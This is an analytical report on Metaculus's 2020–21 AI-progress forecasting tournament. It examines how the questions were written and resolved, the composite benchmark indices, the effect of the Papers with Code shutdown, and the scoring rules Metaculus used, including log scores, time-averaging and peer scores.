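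Repeating indicators was a reasonable way to study the effect of horizon, one of the organizers' stated aims. It was a weaker way to test whether people expect too much or too little from AI, because 69 different indicators would have provided more evidence than 30 indicators with repeats.

### Questions too distant to pay for

Metaculus called the long-range questions in each round "out-of-sample" questions, meaning that they would resolve after it had judged the tournament and paid the winners, usually more than two years ahead. Statisticians normally use the term for data that they did not use to build a model. Metaculus told entrants that these might be the most important questions for understanding the future of AI, and planned to use the answers in the essay competition and to train its systems on long-range forecasts.

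The long-range questions, the longest of which run to 2031, could not count for prizes because nobody would know who had been right until long after the money was due. Metaculus could have held back part of the prize fund, but at an interest rate of 5%, $100 paid in ten years is worth only about $61 today, and forecasters would have had to trust that the site would still exist to pay them. It could instead have paid people whose forecasts came closest to the crowd's later forecast. That would have settled the prizes sooner but rewarded forecasters for guessing what others would think, even if the others were wrong.

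Metaculus made the answers compulsory anyway, because optional questions would have drawn answers mainly from people with a special interest in the distant future. But an entrant who cared only about the prize money could satisfy the rule by submitting any curve.

Forecasters still had some reasons to take care on the long questions. Metaculus promised to track everyone's performance on them as it did on others, so a careless answer could eventually damage a forecaster's record on the site. Its scores are also averages over the time a question is open, so leaving a bad forecast in place for years would lower a forecaster's score. This probably mattered to the regulars, many of whom used the site for its own sake, but less to people who had come for the prizes. Participation was healthy, with 79 people forecasting the number of AI safety papers through 2026, compared with 84 for the equivalent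 six-month question. These counts don't measure how much thought people gave their forecasts.

### Conflicts between the official dates

Entrants who read several of Metaculus' pages would have found three contradictions about the horizons and dates.

On its leaderboard, Metaculus describes the Hill Climbing Round as covering "6-months and longer timeframes", but its rules give 12 months. The rules are right, since the questions opened in January 2021 and concerned January 2022. The leaderboard wording would fit the Maximum Likelihood Round, so someone may have copied that round's description and changed only the name.

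Metaculus also gave two opening dates for the Deep Learning Round. In an overview for entrants, it announced that the round would run from mid-January to mid-April 2021, a month longer than the two months the rules allowed. The round's leaderboard lists 13 February 2021 as the opening date, and the COCO question for February 2023 opened a day later. Hypermind's parallel contest began on 16 February, according to ActuIA, which also fits the later opening.

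February is the better date for the round, although Metaculus gives a start date of 14 January on the newer project page. A simpler explanation than an earlier start is that the page took its date from the oldest question. Metaculus grouped some questions about different dates into one, and the question on the largest training run, which covers both January 2022 and February 2023, opened on 14 January.

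The remaining conflict could have affected how people forecast. In the FAQ accompanying the overview, Metaculus said that questions running beyond about mid-February 2022 would not count toward performance and that the prizes were due to be paid by 2022. But the Deep Learning Prize was for questions about February 2023, so applying the cut-off literally would have left that round with almost nothing to score.

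In practice Metaculus did score it, with up to 26 questions for each entrant. The FAQ's "2022" may have been a slip for 2023, because the entry was about questions "longer than 2 years in the future" and two years from the opening of the Deep Learning Round is mid-February 2023. Or the organizers may have planned to stop scoring after a year and then changed their minds. Either way, an entrant who relied on the FAQ had reason to expect no prize money for the two-year questions.

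### Where the longest questions stand

As of early December 2026, the first large group of long-range questions is about to come due. Metaculus kept these questions open to new forecasts for much longer than the rounds lasted. Questions from the Maximum Likelihood Round closed in February 2025, those from the Hill Climbing Round in March and those from the Deep Learning Round in April, each four years after its round. That explains why two of the newer project pages have an end date of 15 April 2025.

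The estimates Metaculus now shows are not the ones entrants made for the tournament. The question on AI safety papers closed less than two years before its target date, so to test six-year forecasting, an analyst would have to go back to the forecasts as they stood in early 2021.

| Indicator | Resolution due | Last estimate | Earlier result, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-1 accuracy | 13 December 2026 | 93.7% | 88.3% (January 2022) |
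| Image classification index | 13 December 2026 | 204 | 128.9 (February 2023) |
| Object detection index | 13 December 2026 | 188 | 135.3 (February 2023) |
| AI safety papers, 2021–2026 | 31 December 2026 | 7,121 | 1,211 (two years to February 2023) |
| Few-shot learning papers, 2020–2026 | 31 December 2026 | over 20,000 | 4,089 (two years to February 2023) |
| Reinforcement learning papers, 2021–2026 | 31 December 2026 | 35,600 | 7,202 (two years to February 2023) |
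| Fastest supercomputer, June 2030 | 31 May 2030 | 49.9 exaFLOPS | 1.10 exaFLOPS (November 2022) |
| Reinforcement learning papers, 2021–2030 | 31 December 2030 | over 50,000 | 7,202 (two years to February 2023) |
| AI safety papers, 2021–2031 | 13 February 2031 | 14,500 | 1,211 (two years to February 2023) |

The two indices are composite measures that Metaculus defined for the tournament. Metaculus puts the middle half of the forecasts at 176 to 247 for image classification and 162 to 220 for object detection. The image classification index rose by eight points between June 2021 and February 2023, and at that pace it would reach about 147. For object detection, the same calculation gives about 166. An index need not rise at a constant pace, but the image classification forecast requires a considerable acceleration.

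At least one long-horizon benchmark question has already resolved. It concerned miniImageNet, which tests whether a system can recognize a kind of object after seeing a single example. Metaculus recorded 86.11% for December 2024, unchanged from February 2023, while the community had expected 88.1%. For December 2026, Metaculus shows a median forecast of 91%, a gain of about five points on a benchmark that had not improved for nearly two years.

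To reach the estimated six-year total of 7,121 AI safety papers, the number published each year would have to grow by about 30% annually from the 560 that Metaculus counted in the year to mid-January 2022. Growth in the following year was about 16%, and at that rate the total would be about 5,000. In an older copy of the question, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 4,657 to 10,220, so either total would be unsurprising.

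The ten-year question on the same indicator is hard to reconcile with this. The Metaculus estimate is 14,500 papers from February 2021 to February 2031, which leaves about 7,400 for the four years after 2026, or 1,800 a year. But with growth of 30% a year, researchers would already be publishing about 2,100 in 2026. Together, the two estimates imply that the field will shrink. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up exactly, and different numbers of people answered them, but forecasters with money at stake on both might have noticed the mismatch.

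The estimates for two of the paper counts are now above the highest answer Metaculus allowed. In September 2024 the estimate for few-shot learning was 19,200, just below the upper limit of 20,000, and Metaculus (2020) now shows it as above the limit. The estimate for reinforcement learning papers through 2030 likewise went from 49,800 to more than 50,000. Forecasters can say that the answer will be above the limit but not how far above, so the estimates lose most of their value when the numbers become large. For reinforcement learning papers through 2026, Metaculus (2021) has a usable estimate of 35,600.

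The supercomputer forecast already looks much too high. The fastest machine in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the June 2026 edition of the list, is LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaFLOPS. The record has doubled in the three and a half years since November 2022. At the same rate it would be just under 5 exaFLOPS in June 2030, a tenth of the median forecast. Even Metaculus's lower quartile, 20.1 exaFLOPS, would require the record to grow ninefold in four years.

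Reaching the median of 49.9 would require growth of about 2.2-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold that Pilz and colleagues estimated for the leading AI supercomputers. Forecasters may have been thinking of the AI industry's machines, many of which never appear in the TOP500.

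## Writing questions that can be settled

Several of the tournament's six-year questions are due to be settled in December 2026, using wording that Metaculus fixed in December 2020. That wording has to specify the quantity, the date, the data source, what counts and the range of allowed answers. Ideally, it also covers what to do if the source disappears.

### The parts of a question

In a typical publication question, Metaculus (2020) asked how many papers on few-shot learning researchers would post on arXiv from 14 December 2020 to 14 June 2021. arXiv has broad categories such as computer vision but none for few-shot learning, so the person counting has to search for words. A search for "few-shot" would include a paper that uses the phrase once in passing and miss one that calls the same technique "learning from limited data". Two people can expect the same total only if they have the exact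 search terms and know whether to search titles, summaries or full texts.

Another forecasting site avoided the problem by using arXiv's own categories. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) has archived the question with its full terms:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Quantity | AI papers posted on arXiv |
| Dates | 1 July to 31 December 2021, inclusive |
| What counts | Any paper labeled artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning or robotics |
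| Source | arXiv data received by CSET, a technology and security research center at Georgetown University |
| Allowed answers | Five brackets, from under 26,000 to over 32,000 |
| If the data change | Notify forecasters of any significant revision and save a new copy of the data |

The word "any" matters because researchers often file one paper under several categories, and adding up the five totals would count it more than once. The saved copies matter because a data supplier can revise old figures after a forecaster has used them. arXiv's labels are too broad to isolate a topic like few-shot learning, so Metaculus couldn't have relied on them alone.

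The question was carefully worded, but the forecast was poor. The crowd gave only a 1% chance to the correct answer, which was under 26,000. An earlier version of the question, covering July to September 2020, had resolved at 10,808, so a six-month total with no growth would have been about 21,600. Forecasters put 89% on more than 28,000, which would have required growth of at least about 30%. Like the Metaculus crowd, they expected the number of papers to grow faster than it did.

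The dates made the Metaculus version easier to forecast. Metaculus began counting few-shot papers on the day the question opened and accepted forecasts until 13 February, a third of the way through the six-month period. Forecasters could have counted the papers so far and extended the trend. Their median was 749, and the result was 744. On the RAND question, forecasting closed on 1 July, the day the count began.

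This head start shrank to a sixth of the counting period in the Hill Climbing Round and a twelfth in the Deep Learning Round. Overestimates of the number of papers on vision, language and reinforcement learning grew from round to round, starting at 6–13%. Longer horizons would produce much the same pattern, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the shrinking head start.

Dates can also be wrong. In Prieto's data, the Hill Climbing question on multi-modal learning is dated 14 December 2021 to 14 January 2022, a single month. The recorded answer was 248 papers, more than twice the 109 that Metaculus had counted for the six months to June 2021. The period almost certainly should have started on 14 January 2021. Forecasters seem to have understood this, since their median was 259. In its approval checklist, Metaculus tells moderators to check that a headline does not claim more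 or less than the detailed criteria. That check would have caught the error if the criteria had the right dates.

The allowed range for the few-shot question ran from 450 to 1,200. Both ends were open, so forecasters could assign probability to answers outside the range, which a closed end would not allow. They assigned 4.7% below the range and 1.4% above it. Metaculus advises authors to choose ranges that are likely to contain the answer, which becomes much harder over ten years. For reinforcement learning papers through 2030, the last community forecast on Metaculus (2020) gave a 54.5% probability that the number would exceed the limit of 50,000.

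Question writers can also name a fallback in case the source fails. A Metaculus template from April 2020, eight months before the tournament, includes a question on unemployment claims that relies on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or on a New York Times article if the bureau's figures become unavailable. If neither gives a clear answer, the question resolves as ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* also recommends naming a fallback, and checking that the source is likely to exist when the question comes due. Some tournament questions run for six to ten years, so they need a fallback far more than the template question, which ran for 11 months.

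### The composite indices

The most elaborate quantities were the Image Classification Performance Index and the Object Detection Performance Index. Metaculus defined each one within its questions as a combination of results on several benchmarks. In its simplest form, such an index is:

Iₜ = 100 × Σ wⱼ × (sⱼ,ₜ / sⱼ,₀)

Here sⱼ,ₜ is the record on benchmark j at date t, sⱼ,₀ is the record on a chosen starting date, and wⱼ is the benchmark's weight. The weights add up to 1, so the index starts at 100. If there are five equally weighted benchmarks, all still at their starting values, a paper that raises one record by 10% raises the index by only 2%.

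How much this smooths the result depends on how often records move together. If k benchmarks each have relative changes with standard deviation σ, and any two of them have correlation ρ, then:

standard deviation of the index = σ × √((1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k)

An index of five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.2 between them varies 40% less than a single benchmark does. If the correlation is 1, combining them doesn't reduce the variation. Image researchers often test a new system on several benchmarks and publish the results together, so the correlation is probably well above zero.

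An index should be harder to forecast in other ways. Forecasters cannot look up its history on a leaderboard, so they have to reconstruct past values from the records of every component. They also have to judge which components still have room to improve, since a test on which systems already score 99% can contribute almost nothing.

But the forecasts for the indices were better than those for single benchmarks. Five of the six index results fell within the middle half of the Metaculus prediction, compared with 3 of the 13 results for individual image benchmarks. This is probably because a single record often goes unchanged for months, which can lead forecasters to predict no change. An index has several components, and at least one is likely to change, so forecasters spread their probability more widely.

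The one index result outside the middle half fits this explanation. Prieto notes that the image classification forecast for June 2021 began close to the eventual answer but fell while the question was open, presumably because no new record appeared. The final median was 115.47, below both answers that Metaculus has given for the question.

Metaculus seems to have changed three of the index answers after Prieto collected them:

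| Index and date | Answer in Prieto's data | Answer Metaculus now shows |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2021 | 120.87 | 118.29 |
| Image classification, January 2022 | 123.71 | 121.13 |
| Image classification, February 2023 | 128.94 | 128.94 |
| Object detection, June 2021 | 121.81 | 121.81 |
| Object detection, January 2022 | 125.77 | 124.32 |

The dates of all three changed answers have changed too. Prieto's horizons imply that Metaculus recorded the answers in November 2021 and March 2022, but Metaculus now lists the questions' target dates instead. The object detection answer for June 2021 did not change and still has its November date. Both image classification answers fell by exactly 2.58 points. In an index that adds up weighted scores, this would happen if someone had corrected the same component on both dates.

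Metaculus allows administrators to settle a question again when they find an error, so this is within the rules. But an index takes a lot of work to settle, and an evaluator can easily end up with outdated answers. With the new figures, the median forecast for image classification in January 2022 becomes a slight overestimate instead of a slight underestimate. The index also rose faster than in the old figures, but at the revised pace it would reach about 153 in December 2026, still far below the community's forecast.

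### Three benchmark questions that went wrong

The WikiText-103 questions excluded language models trained on extra text. At first Metaculus put this condition in the fine print, while Papers with Code, the website where most people looked up records, listed models that did not meet it. For example, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM had reached a perplexity of 10.8 (lower is better) in 2019 after training on a large amount of other text. The answer for June 2021 was 15.79, so anyone who relied on the leaderboard would have started about five points too low.

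The condition was defensible because it separates better methods from more training text, and some forecasters might reasonably want to predict only better methods. But forecasters could not easily find out which results qualified. Metaculus' WikiText-103 page (2020), which groups several dates, has 31 comments, compared with 4 on the six-month question about AI safety papers. The page also stayed open for four years, so not all the comments can be about the rule, but Prieto points to a thread there in which forecasters tried to work out what counted.

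For the last round, Metaculus moved the condition into the headline. Metaculus' WikiText-103 question for February 2023 (2021) covers only models "not trained on extra data". The organizers had evidently noticed the confusion, since they made the same change for One Billion Word and three image benchmarks, and specified "all models" for COCO. The clearer wording did little to improve accuracy on WikiText-103, where the Metaculus prediction was 15.73, almost the same as the old record, and the result was 14.80. By then, forecasters expected too little progress under the rule, whether or not they understood it.

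The Cityscapes questions are harder to explain. Cityscapes is a collection of photographs of city streets in which a system has to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. For each type of object, researchers compute the intersection over union:

IoU = correctly labeled pixels / (correctly labeled pixels + false alarms + missed pixels)

If a system labels 100 pixels as road, 90 of them correctly, and misses 20 other road pixels, its score for road is 90 / (90 + 10 + 20), or 75%. The mean IoU is the average of these scores over all types of object.

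The Metaculus prediction for June 2021 was 83.34%, with an interquartile range of only a tenth of a point. The answer was 84.30%. When Prieto checked Papers with Code, neither that answer nor the starting record implied by the question's description matched the site. The community prediction had also been below the site's record for the whole time the question was open, even though the record could only stay the same or rise.

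The most likely explanation is again a rule about training data. In the last round, Metaculus limited the Cityscapes question to models without extra training data, and the answer was 84.40%, the same as for January 2022. If the earlier questions had the same limit, the higher scores on Papers with Code may have come from models that didn't qualify. That would explain why the forecasts were below the site's record, but not necessarily why the starting record was wrong. Without knowing which paper set the starting record, an analyst can't tell whether the forecasters missed real progress or worked from a faulty description.

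The Montezuma's Revenge questions had a clear record and a sensible range, but they were the wrong type of question. Metaculus set a closed lower end at 43,791 points, apparently the standing record, which is reasonable because a record can't go down. But nobody beat the record, so the answer for both January 2022 and February 2023 was exactly the lower end.

Forecasters had to express the chance of no change as a tall spike against that edge. The log score depends on how densely a forecast concentrates probability around the answer, compared with an even spread over the range. If half of the probability lies within 1% of the range, the density there is 50 times that of an even spread. These spikes produced log scores of 6.82 and 5.34, the highest and fourth highest among the 69 resolved questions. The January 2022 forecast had a median of 45,357, close to the answer. The February 2023 forecast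 also scored highly, although a second peak near the top of the range raised its median to about 1.48 million, 34 times the answer.

Prieto calls the January 2022 score "slightly fake" and notes a weaker version of the same problem for WikiSQL in February 2023. Parallel's *Best practices for question writing* includes badly chosen numbers in its list of common failures, but moving the lower end of the range would not have solved this one. It would be better to treat the chance of no change separately:

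P(result ≤ x) = p + (1 − p) × F(x), for any x at or above the current record

Here p is the probability that nobody beats the record, and F describes how high the new record would be if someone did. Metaculus could have asked a yes-or-no question for p and a second question for F that counted only if the record fell. A forecaster would then get credit for expecting no change without also getting an enormous score for a spike. This would have doubled the number of questions, and in this case the second would never have counted.

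### Ambiguous results and the final say

In the tournament's rules, Metaculus promised to avoid ambiguous results as far as possible. If a question's result was ambiguous, entrants would no longer need to have answered it to qualify for prizes. This was fair to people who had skipped a badly written question, but it applied only in hindsight, because entrants had to finish forecasting by April 2021 and some ambiguities became visible only when the answers came due. Someone who had missed one question would have been ineligible for prizes unless Metaculus later declared it ambiguous.

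Metaculus does not score ambiguous questions, so forecasters' work on them is lost. This happened to the near-copy of the COCO question. Such losses are common in forecasting. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) notes that even professionally written questions often need annulment or lead to disputes.

Metaculus has since split these cases into two categories. A question is now "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. Administrators could not annul questions until April 2023, two months after the last scored questions came due, so before then they would have used "ambiguous" for both.

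Canceling a question is fair to the people who answered it but can distort later forecasts. Suppose administrators will settle a yes-or-no question if the event clearly happens but cancel it otherwise, because nobody can prove that it didn't. A forecaster who thinks the event has a 10% chance would still do best to answer 100%, since the forecast is scored only if the event happens. Metaculus therefore cancels such questions even when the event does happen. Benchmark questions have a milder version of the problem. If Metaculus tends to cancel questions about benchmarks that researchers abandon, forecasters have a reason to consider only futures in which the benchmark stays popular, and in those its record is probably higher.

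The rules also let Metaculus decide every final answer "at its discretion." Metaculus wrote the questions, settled them and paid the winners, and entrants could not appeal to an outside body. Some discretion is unavoidable because no author can anticipate every outcome, and a sensible reading of a faulty question may be fairer than a rigid one. Metaculus limits its discretion by following the written criteria wherever possible. It also requires stronger evidence for complaints about unclear wording if nobody raised them while the question was open, which encourages forecasters to report faults early. It now sometimes names a resolution council for its most important questions, but this would have been expensive for 111 questions about published statistics.

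### When the leaderboard disappears

Papers with Code was a free website that linked research papers to their software and ranked the results on each benchmark. According to Coursera, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018 and Facebook bought it in December 2019, a year before the tournament. Researchers submitted their own work without a central editorial team, which kept the rankings current but probably made it harder to separate results obtained under different training rules.

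Meta closed Papers with Code on 24 July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) says the site shut down without notice, and that users first saw error messages and then lost access to the leaderboards. The old address now leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Codesota offers its own site as a successor, so it has a reason to emphasize the loss, but users on a forum for researchers also said the site disappeared suddenly.

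Two partial substitutes exist. Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) directs readers to a final copy of the data on GitHub, which can help to check the tournament's earlier answers but contains nothing after July 2025. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a revival that Niels, a Hugging Face engineer, launched in May 2026. After a week it had about 3,000 results, including ones for COCO object detection, but Niels was adding them gradually, starting with models that Hugging Face's own software supports, so a record from a lesser-known system could be missing.

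Unless a question's terms say otherwise, Metaculus tells administrators to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one if they can, and allows them to annul the question. Past decisions give little idea of which they will choose for the tournament's questions. Metaculus annulled a similar question from its AI essay contest, but gives no reason. *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (Barnett, 2021) asked for the record at the end of 2024 on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models. The listed resolution date is 1 January 2025, more than six months before the site closed. The closure may still be the cause, because Metaculus sometimes lists the target date instead of the date it recorded an answer.

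The ImageNet, WikiText-103 and composite index questions are due on 13 December 2026, and Metaculus has not yet settled them. Forecasting on them ended before Papers with Code closed, so the final forecasts could not account for the loss of its leaderboards. For ImageNet, an administrator could search recent papers for the highest reported accuracy. WikiText-103 requires more work, because the administrator also has to check how the developers trained each model.

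The indices are the most vulnerable to missing records because they need a current score for every component. If each of five benchmarks independently has a 90% chance of still having a reliable record, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An administrator could carry forward the last known score for a missing benchmark, but that would make the index too low if researchers had since improved on it. Averaging several benchmarks made the indices less sensitive to a single surprising paper, but it also made a missing source more likely. Paper counts due on 31 December are much easier to settle because arXiv is still running and anyone with the search terms can repeat the count.

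## Scoring the forecasts

After recording an answer, Metaculus scored each person's forecast. It told entrants that the details of the scoring were complicated, but that they should expect their highest score from reporting what they truly believed. It also explained that they would earn points both for being right and for being more right than the community, and that each score would be an average over the time the question was open.

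These are features of the points system that Metaculus used across its whole site. Metaculus (2022) dates its first separate scoring system for tournaments to April 2021, the month forecasting on AI progress ended.

### Why honest forecasts have to score best

A scoring rule can easily reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says 17% and scores 0.72 on average, but someone who says 5% scores 0.80. Forecasters would learn to report exaggerated probabilities.

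A rule is called proper if nobody can expect a better score by stating something other than their real belief. The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, has this property. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states q. The forecaster's expected score is:

E(q) = p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this function is:

dE/dq = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q × (1 − q))

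The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so a forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating p. The same holds when the forecast is a curve over a range of numbers and the score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the answer.

In an example from Metaculus, a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect to score 28 points by forecasting 80%, 21 by forecasting 90%, and −34 by forecasting 99%. The 99% forecast would score highest if the event happened, but would lose far more points if it didn't.

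*Who has the best probabilities?*, a 2025 paper on scoring rules, connects the log score to gambling. Suppose a gambler correctly believes that an event is 80% likely and can bet on it at even odds. Kelly betting, the strategy that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run, would stake 60% of the bankroll each time (2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning). The logarithm of the bankroll then grows by an average of 0.193 per bet, which equals the difference in expected log score between the gambler's 80% and the bookmaker's 50%.

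The Brier score, which uses squared errors, is also a proper rule, and it penalizes confident mistakes less than the log score does. In an essay on its scoring changes, Metaculus explains that it prefers logarithms because they are more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and it wants to forecast unlikely events with large consequences. Both rules work as intended only if forecasters want as many points as possible, and prizes paid by rank can undermine that.

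### The points formula of 2020–21

Metaculus still publishes the formula for its old points. At any moment, a forecaster's score on a yes-or-no question was:

S = a(N) × L + b(N) × B

N is the number of people forecasting on the question. L measures accuracy, and B measures how the forecaster did against everyone else.

L = log₂(p / 0.5) if the event happens, and log₂((1 − p) / 0.5) if it doesn't

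Here p is the forecaster's stated probability. The logarithm is base 2, so L increases by 1 each time the probability given to the correct answer doubles. A forecast of 50% gives an L of zero.

B works like a set of bets against every other forecaster. A forecaster who gives a higher probability than an opponent who said r wins 1 − r if the event happens and loses r if it doesn't. If the forecaster gives a lower probability, the signs are reversed. Metaculus calls this constant pool betting because the amount at risk and the possible gain add up to 1. B can range from −2 to 2, which suggests that Metaculus doubled these amounts. To save computing time, Metaculus replaced the opponents' actual forecasts with a smooth curve fitted to them.

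The weights a and b increased with the number of forecasters. The published versions date from after May 2022, when Metaculus dropped a 50% bonus paid at the close of a question and multiplied all points by 1.5 instead. Dividing by 1.5 should give the weights in force during the tournament:

a(N) = 30 + 10 × log₂(1 + N/30)

b(N) = 20 × log₂(1 + N/30)

Suppose 30 people are forecasting, so a is 40 and b is 20, and everyone else says 60%. Ignoring the bonus, someone who believes 80% and says so would gain about 43 points if the event happened and lose about 77 if it didn't, for an expected gain of 19 points. Copying the crowd's 60% would give that person an expected gain of about 6. Both parts of the formula contribute to the extra reward for being right when the crowd is less sure.

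The formula covers only yes-or-no questions, and all 69 resolved questions asked for a number, so it doesn't fully explain the tournament's scores. For a number, Metaculus would naturally have replaced p/0.5 with the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the answer, relative to an even spread. But Metaculus may have used different weights, and it doesn't explain how two forecasters' curves would be scored in a bet against each other.

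If the same weights applied, the overall ranking favored the short-range questions, which would not have suited a funder interested in the distant future. The miniImageNet question for June 2021 had 100 forecasters, and the one for February 2023 had 30. With 100 forecasters, the weight on accuracy (a) is 51 and the weight on beating the crowd (b) is 42, so accuracy counted for 28% more on the earlier question and beating the crowd counted for twice as much.

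### Points for everyone

As a side effect, the bets could reward a forecaster who knew nothing about the question. Suppose a forecaster says 50%, while one opponent says 30% and another says 70%. If the event happens, the forecaster wins 0.7 from the first opponent and loses 0.3 to the second. If it doesn't, the forecaster loses 0.3 to the first and wins 0.7 from the second. The net gain is 0.4 either way. In general, when two people disagree, their combined gain from betting with each other equals the gap between their forecasts, whatever the outcome.

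In March 2021, while the tournament's last round was open, this became a public dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo accepted that the rule was proper but objected that it rewarded forecasting without thinking, since someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions would earn more than someone who spent an hour on one. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that a small average gain encouraged people to make many predictions, which made the site more useful. The best strategy for a lazy forecaster was to copy the crowd, which would leave the combined forecast unchanged.

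The objection applied less to the tournament, because anyone who wanted a prize had to answer every question in the round, so nobody could win by answering more questions than the others. But forecasters could still meet this requirement with little effort by copying the crowd. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten said that copying typically earned about 15 points a question and that the site's best users earned much more.

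### A narrow and a wide forecast

The SuperGLUE question shows how confidence affects the log score. The community's final median for 14 June 2021 was about 90.5, and the result was 90.4. Metaculus set the top of the range at 94, and this example assumes the bottom was 89, making the range five points wide.

Two forecasters each center a bell curve on 90.5, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 0.5. At 90.4, the narrow curve is 12.1 times as high as an even spread over the range, and the wide curve is 3.9 times as high. The table gives the base-2 logarithms of these ratios and what they would have been if the record had reached 90.9.

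| Result | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 90.4 | 3.60 | 1.97 |
| 90.9 | −7.22 | 1.53 |

The narrow forecast scores 1.6 points more than the wide one if the record ends at 90.4 and 8.8 points less if it ends at 90.9. If these were the only two possibilities, the narrow forecast would be the better choice only for someone who gave the higher result less than a 16% chance. The Metaculus community gave a 25% chance to anything above 90.79. Someone who shared that view would probably have scored higher on average with the wide forecast, even though the narrow one scored higher this time.

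The log score depends only on the height of a forecast's probability curve at the actual result, so a forecast can be close and still score badly. The forecast for the COCO record in June 2021 had a median only 2% below the result but a log score of −2.61. Of the two forecasts for GPU price-performance, the one for June 2021 was too high by 22 points per dollar and scored −8.07. The one for January 2022 was too high by 46 but scored better, at −5.67, because forecasters had spread their probability about twice as widely. Many users find this counterintuitive. When Metaculus surveyed them about scores that give credit for near misses, opinion was fairly evenly split, and it kept the existing method.

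Changing the base of the logarithm changes only the scale, since a base-2 score is the natural-log score divided by 0.693. In natural logs, the two forecasts score 2.49 and 1.36 for a result of 90.4. Prieto's log scores seem to use natural logs. On the six-month few-shot question, the middle half of the forecast's probability spanned about 118 papers in a range of 750, so the average probability density there was 3.2 times that of an even spread. Prieto's score of 1.17 for the question is much closer to the natural log of 3.2, which is about 1.15, than to the base-2 log, which is about 1.66.

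### What time-averaging encourages

A forecast on Metaculus stands until its author changes it, and the time before a person's first forecast earns zero points. The SuperGLUE question was open for 61 days, so someone who joined halfway through could earn only about half the averaged points.

According to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, the best system was nearly 20 points behind people when researchers introduced SuperGLUE in 2019. By early January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena had both passed the human score. The question was still open, so forecasters who had answered in December had a good reason to update their forecasts.

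A forecaster who enters the wide curve on the opening day and replaces it with the narrow one on 6 January averages 2.98. The wide curve stands for 23 days and the narrow one for 38. A forecaster who waits until 6 January and enters only the narrow curve averages 2.24. A rough early forecast is therefore worth making, even if the forecaster expects to revise it.

The 50% bonus at closing partly worked against this. If Metaculus based it on the forecast standing at closing, as seems likely, someone who entered in the last minute could still earn a third of the full points. Entering late would have suited the six-month paper counts, where waiting gave forecasters a longer head start.

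Time-averaging keeps the site's forecasts up to date, but it also rewards people who have time to follow the news. Metaculus acknowledges that someone with good judgment can score poorly by forgetting to update. Doing well in this tournament required following about 30 questions per round, and two rounds were open at once from 13 January to 13 February, so free time may have partly determined who won.

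### Beating the crowd and keeping quiet

Rewarding forecasters for beating the crowd encourages them to work where their effort is useful. Metaculus told entrants that hard questions were as worthwhile as easy ones, because a forecast that was poor in absolute terms could still earn plenty of points if everyone else's was worse. A forecaster who had read a paper about object detection that others had missed would earn points from it, but fewer if they mentioned it in a comment and others adjusted their forecasts.

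*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) argues that any tournament that rewards relative accuracy discourages people from sharing information and could reward misleading others. Sempere and Lawsen don't regard deliberate misinformation as an urgent problem while forecasting contests remain small. They note that bad arguments tend to attract criticism, which limits how much anyone can gain by making them.

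The tournament's questions drew few comments. The SuperGLUE question has 71 forecasters and three comments on Metaculus. Metaculus' *What will the highest Exact Match rate of the best-performing model* (2020), the SQuAD2.0 question from the same round, has 60 forecasters and one comment. Nobody commented on the COCO question for June 2021, and Prieto, of Open Philanthropy, could not work out why the forecasters had been so sure that the record would not change.

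This doesn't show that forecasters were hiding what they knew, because writing a comment takes time and earns no points. Sempere and Lawsen report that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, come without an explanation. In the last two rounds, Metaculus required entrants to leave at least three comments to qualify for a prize, but the comments could be on any questions in the round and did not have to be useful.

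A more direct remedy would be to reward people for improving the group's forecast. *Better scoring rules* (Sempere, 2022) proposes three scoring rules designed to encourage collaboration. In the simplest scheme of this kind, everyone receives the score of the combined forecast, so each person gains when others learn something. But people who contribute nothing receive the same reward, which would be awkward in a contest meant to identify the best forecasters.

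### Separate baseline and peer scores

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced its points with two separate scores. The baseline score compares a forecast with an even spread, and the peer score compares it with the other forecasts on the question. For a numerical question, with f as the height of the forecast at the answer:

baseline score = 100 × (ln f − ln f₀) / 2

peer score = 100 × (ln f − average of ln fᵢ) / 2

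Here f₀ is the height of an even spread and the fᵢ are the heights of everyone else's forecasts at the answer. Metaculus does not show the division by 2 in its peer formula, but its stated maximum of 408 for numerical questions implies it. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so nobody can gain just by disagreeing, as they could with the old bets. Metaculus credits Nuño Sempere with first suggesting the idea.

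Metaculus has since calculated these scores for the tournament's questions. On SuperGLUE, the community prediction has a baseline score of 60.6 and a peer score of 33.3. These scores mean that, over the question's life, the probability density the community prediction gave to the result, 90.4, was typically 3.4 times that of an even spread and about twice that of a typical individual's forecast. The old points combined both comparisons in one number.

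Peer scores and baseline scores would have ranked entrants who answered every question on time in nearly the same order. When two people forecast on the same question for the same length of time, and the question has 31 forecasters, the difference between their peer scores is only about 3% larger than the difference between their baseline scores.

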